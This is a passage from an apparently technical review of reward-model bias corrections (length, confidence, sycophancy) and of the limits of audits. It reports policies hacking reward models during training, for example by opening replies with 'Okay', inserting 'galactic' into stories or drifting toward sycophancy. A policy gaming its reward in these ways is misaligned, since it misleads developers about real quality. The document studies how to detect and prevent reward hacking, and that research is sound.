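In the data that defined p, this subtraction makes the average scores of padded and concise solutions exactly equal, even if the two groups also differed in ways other than length. Testing whether it removes a length bias therefore requires other answers. Fein and colleagues report that their corrections also worked on new kinds of data and did not significantly reduce accuracy on RewardBench 2.

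The result for expressions of doubt is the most informative. After the correction, each reward model scored direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where it had ranked the plain answers wrongly. The correction seems to have removed a general penalty on hedging and left a preference that depended on how well the reward model could judge the answer.

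Removing a single direction worked for length, uncertainty and position, but not for sycophancy or model style. This difference is evidence about how the networks represent these biases, but it doesn't show how many sources the biases have, since one group of raters could cause a bias that the network represents in a complicated way.

### Choosing which attributes to remove

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the scoring head instead of the activations. This is mathematically the same kind of operation, because removing p from the activation h has the same effect on the score as replacing the head's weights w with w − (w·p)p. For each new dataset, the method also selects which attributes to correct from a fixed list that includes length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy.

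They first train an autoencoder with one dimension assigned to each attribute. The length dimension, for example, has to follow natural differences in word count and respond correctly when a language model lengthens or shortens an answer. They then calculate C, the covariance between this dimension and the activations, and edit the head:

w_new = w − λ × (w·C)/(C·C) × C.

The number λ sets the strength of the edit. It is chosen to change the scores as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preferences within a limit.

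On a new dataset, the method ranks attributes without preference labels, using how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and how much each edit would change the scores. On JudgeBiasBench, the selected edits included the most effective one in 86% of cases, so this simple attribution was a fairly good guide to what needed correcting.

Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the Hard part of RM-Bench and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. On a set of human preferences selected for conflicts of style, average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. But a weaker preference for style could raise accuracy on such tests without any improvement in judging content, as with Wang and colleagues' reweighted training data.

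The direction C also includes whatever varies with the attribute, so an edit for length may remove some of the reward for accuracy. When Liu and colleagues edited a single attribute using the autoencoder's direction for it, accuracy rose by only about half a point on each benchmark, compared with 6 to 16 points using C. Some of the benefit of using C may therefore come from removing other things that vary with the attribute.

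### How removing one feature can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for a correction that reduces one bias but shifts optimisation onto another feature. Their analysis begins with linear reliance, the set of coefficients that best fits the scores as a weighted sum of listed features:

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦR],

where Φ is the list of features, R is the proxy reward, and E is an average over the audit distribution. This is a regression without a constant term. Removing feature i means subtracting its term:

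corrected score = R − g_i × φ_i,

where φ_i is the feature's value. On the audit distribution, the reliance on feature i is then zero and the other coefficients are unchanged.

The subtraction removes an association, which may differ from a causal effect. In the earlier example, where the score is q + 0.5L, the subtraction leaves q if quality is also on the list. If quality is missing, it leaves q − 0.6L, which penalises length.

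Even a perfectly measured coefficient can have unexpected effects on a policy. Suppose the features of the reference policy's responses follow bell curves with averages of zero and a covariance matrix S, and the score is a weighted sum of them with weights g. The KL-penalised optimum then shifts the average features by

S g / β.

A feature's average therefore depends on the weights of the features it is correlated with, as well as on its own weight.

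Suppose length and confidence each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5, and β is 1. Hedging takes extra words, so suppose also that their correlation is −0.6. Optimisation then raises the average of each by 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2. If a developer removes the weight on length, average confidence rises by 0.5 instead of 0.2, and average length falls by 0.3. Confidence rises more, even though its own weight hasn't changed, because the policy is no longer rewarded for longer responses, which tend to be more hedged.

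Removing a feature also changes the spread of the scores, which acts like a change in β. Here their variance rises from 0.20 to 0.25. If the developer rescaled the corrected scores to their original spread, confidence would still rise by 0.45, so most of the increase comes from the correlation.

The effect of the correction depends on the sign of the correlation. If the correlation were 0.6, the original score would raise both averages by 0.8, and removing the weight on length would reduce the rise in confidence to 0.5. The correction would then reduce both biases.

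Lamparth and colleagues found a negative correlation of this kind between length and sycophancy. They examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour siding with the user. But the link may depend on the type of response, because yes-or-no verdicts that the researchers asked for separately had no reliable association with length.

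### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

To test for substitution in training, Lamparth and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This reinforcement learning method samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If the rewards are 5, 3, 2 and 2, the average is 3 and the differences are 2, 0, −1 and −1. Training then makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely. The usual version also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation.

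The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model. λ points were subtracted from the score for every 100 tokens, and four policies were trained at each of three values of λ. The table shows the averages. Stated confidence is the probability the policy gave that its answer to a TriviaQA question was correct. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions with free-form answers.

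| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction worked.

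The results fit the idea of substitution less well than they first appear to. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of this increase came from lower accuracy and 0.04 from higher confidence. It is unclear why a shift towards confidence would make the policy answer fewer questions correctly. The 95% interval for accuracy with the largest penalty was also wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. Despite the link between length and sycophancy, the policies did not become significantly more likely to abandon correct answers when a user questioned them.

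The experiment is also an imperfect test of removing an identified source, because there was little length hacking to remove. Without a penalty, training increased the average response by only 12 tokens, though responses were capped at 256 tokens. The researchers chose the penalty sizes in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length. Fein and colleagues had also found that several newer reward models already penalise wordy answers. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but an accurately measured correction might have done less.

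### Published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections by applying them to five reward models and selecting responses with best-of-N. One, a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

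However, best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. After the correction, the scores of all four newer reward models became negatively correlated with length among such answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On GSM8K, all five reward models ended with a positive correlation between score and length within prompts, and in the four newer ones it was stronger than before.

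Differences between prompts could explain both results. Suppose 100 extra words add 1 point among answers to the same prompt, but the slope across the whole dataset is 3 points because prompts that need long answers also get higher scores. Subtracting 3 points per 100 words turns the effect within each prompt from +1 to −2. If long answers instead tend to come from hard problems with low scores, the overall slope might be −2, and subtracting it would turn the effect from +1 to +3. To avoid this, Lamparth and colleagues recommend subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the features before estimating reliance.

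The calibration lowered the selected answers' length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval in two cases and raised it in two others. It also lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3.6 points in one case. Two of the declines were larger than the margin of error.

Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a linear direction, did better, improving estimated true reward for four of the five reward models. The two studies share three authors, who still list this method among those that lowered true reward in at least one setting.

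### What an audit cannot distinguish

Whether a correction worked depends on how the policy optimised against the corrected score differs from the one optimised against the original. Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes by whether true reward changes and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes:

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
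|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Measurements on the audit distribution alone cannot reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the analyst knows the true reward of every audited response. The proof constructs four situations that look identical in the audit but have different outcomes.

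In all four, the proxy reward is length + confidence + quality, the true reward is quality, and the features are independent in the audit distribution. The developer removes length from the score. Only the correlations among the reference policy's responses differ. With all variances and β equal to 1, the formula for the shift in averages gives:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
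|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audited responses and both versions of the score are the same in all four rows, so any benchmark that uses only these will give the same result for each row. Adding more features or test pairs to the audit does not help.

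The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence where this table has −0.5. With +0.5, confidence falls in the cases of contaminated success and substitution, and the fall counts as redirection because the definition includes changes in either direction. That definition seems too broad, since a correction that also reduces overconfidence is usually welcome. Using −0.5 avoids the problem without weakening the theorem.

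The theorem assumes that scores are bounded on the reference policy's responses, that no listed feature duplicates the others, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. It also assumes that training reaches the KL-penalised optimum. The proof depends most on the difference between the audit distribution and the reference policy's responses. A developer who audits the reference policy's own responses and knows β can estimate how the optimised policy will behave by weighting each response by exp(score/β). But this estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces, which is also where heavy-tailed errors cause harm.

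The theorem shows only that audits can fail. An audit can still help to choose between reward models, even though it can't prove that a correction succeeded. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the resulting policies under best-of-N, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning.

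The choice of audit distribution can also reverse the correction. In a simulation where the score depended on both a feature and its square, the measured reliance on the feature was 1.0 when the feature averaged zero in the audit and −1.4 when its average was 1.5 standard deviations lower. A developer using the second audit would have added a bonus for the feature instead of removing one.

### What is enough to certify a correction

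A companion theorem shows that an analyst can determine the type of outcome from the average true reward and the average of every listed spurious feature under both optimised policies. This is almost true by definition, because these averages define the outcomes. Obtaining them is harder, since it requires a measure of true reward and a list of the features that count as spurious.

Any certificate covers only the features on that list. A developer who measures length, confidence and sycophancy can rule out substitution among those three, but the policy may have started inventing quotations. The classification also uses only averages. If a policy became more confident on half of its answers and less confident on the other half, its average confidence might not change.

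Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers run best-of-N or a short period of reinforcement learning on at least two reference policies of different origins. Developers should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and report any change in the spread of the scores. If true reward falls, the developer can repeat the test with only part of the correction. If a smaller correction raises true reward, the full one was too strong; if none helps, the feature probably carried useful information about quality.

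None of the 30 surveyed papers on bias mitigation reports enough evidence to show success by this standard. Five of the methods lowered true reward in at least one setting, including the two that were re-tested. Twelve others improved true reward in a trained or selected policy but did not track a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure how true reward changed in a policy. No paper measured confidence, the feature that rose in the length-penalty experiment, in the optimised policy. The survey shows that the published evidence can't rule out substitution, not that most of these corrections failed.

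### Corrections that improved the policy

Some corrections have passed at least part of this test. When Beigi and colleagues removed flagged features from a reconstructed reward, for example, estimated true reward rose and needless refusals fell. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the scores of an older reward model, RM-Mistral, before and after editing its scoring head. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the responses, with quality on a scale from 1 to 10:

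| Policy | Training reward | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edited reward produced less verbosity and sycophancy in both policies. Quality improved for Qwen and hardly changed for Llama. Here the original reward had made answers longer, by 57 words for Qwen, so there was a bias to remove. These results are better evidence for the attribution than the gains on style benchmarks, but the ratings come from a single language model and do not cover confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that worsened under the length penalty.

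### Penalties that change during training

A developer who corrects a reward model before training has to predict what the policy will exploit. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, instead look for hacks while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses along with their scores. It looks for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to favour and can write one new penalty. A smaller language model then checks every response against the current penalties:

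reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply.

The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on clinical counselling and on short stories, using a different reward model for each. They used external benchmarks to estimate true reward. The late scores in this table are averages over the last quarter of training.

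| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark score | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

On both tasks, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered the benchmark score while the reward model's score kept rising. The penalties largely prevented this decline. Even late in training, the policies trained with penalties scored better on the benchmark than the others did at their best, so stopping early would not have achieved the same result.

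The penalties covered some very specific habits. Without the penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end of training almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, replies beginning with "Okay" became more common at the same rate until a penalty explicitly covered them.

In counselling, the system discovered 20 behaviours. By the end of training, replies from the policy without penalties showed more than four of them on average, compared with fewer than two for the policy with penalties. Most of these behaviours became common without any penalties, so they were not substitutes created by the penalties. The count does not include hacks that the language model failed to notice.

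Some of the improvement may also have come from the language models' own standards of good counselling. Half of the late gain on the counselling benchmark came from one of its five scales, the quality of AI-specific communication, which rose from 2.52 to 3.66. Clinical accuracy and competence rose only from 3.54 to 3.73. Comparing the method with a fixed list of penalties that the same language model wrote before training would show how much the continual updates contributed.

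Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had discovered, which is the most direct way to correct it. The policy still hacked the retrained model, and adding penalties during training again worked better than using the reward model alone. Removing known hacks from a reward model is therefore not enough to make it safe to optimise against, even when the hacks came from a policy's own responses.
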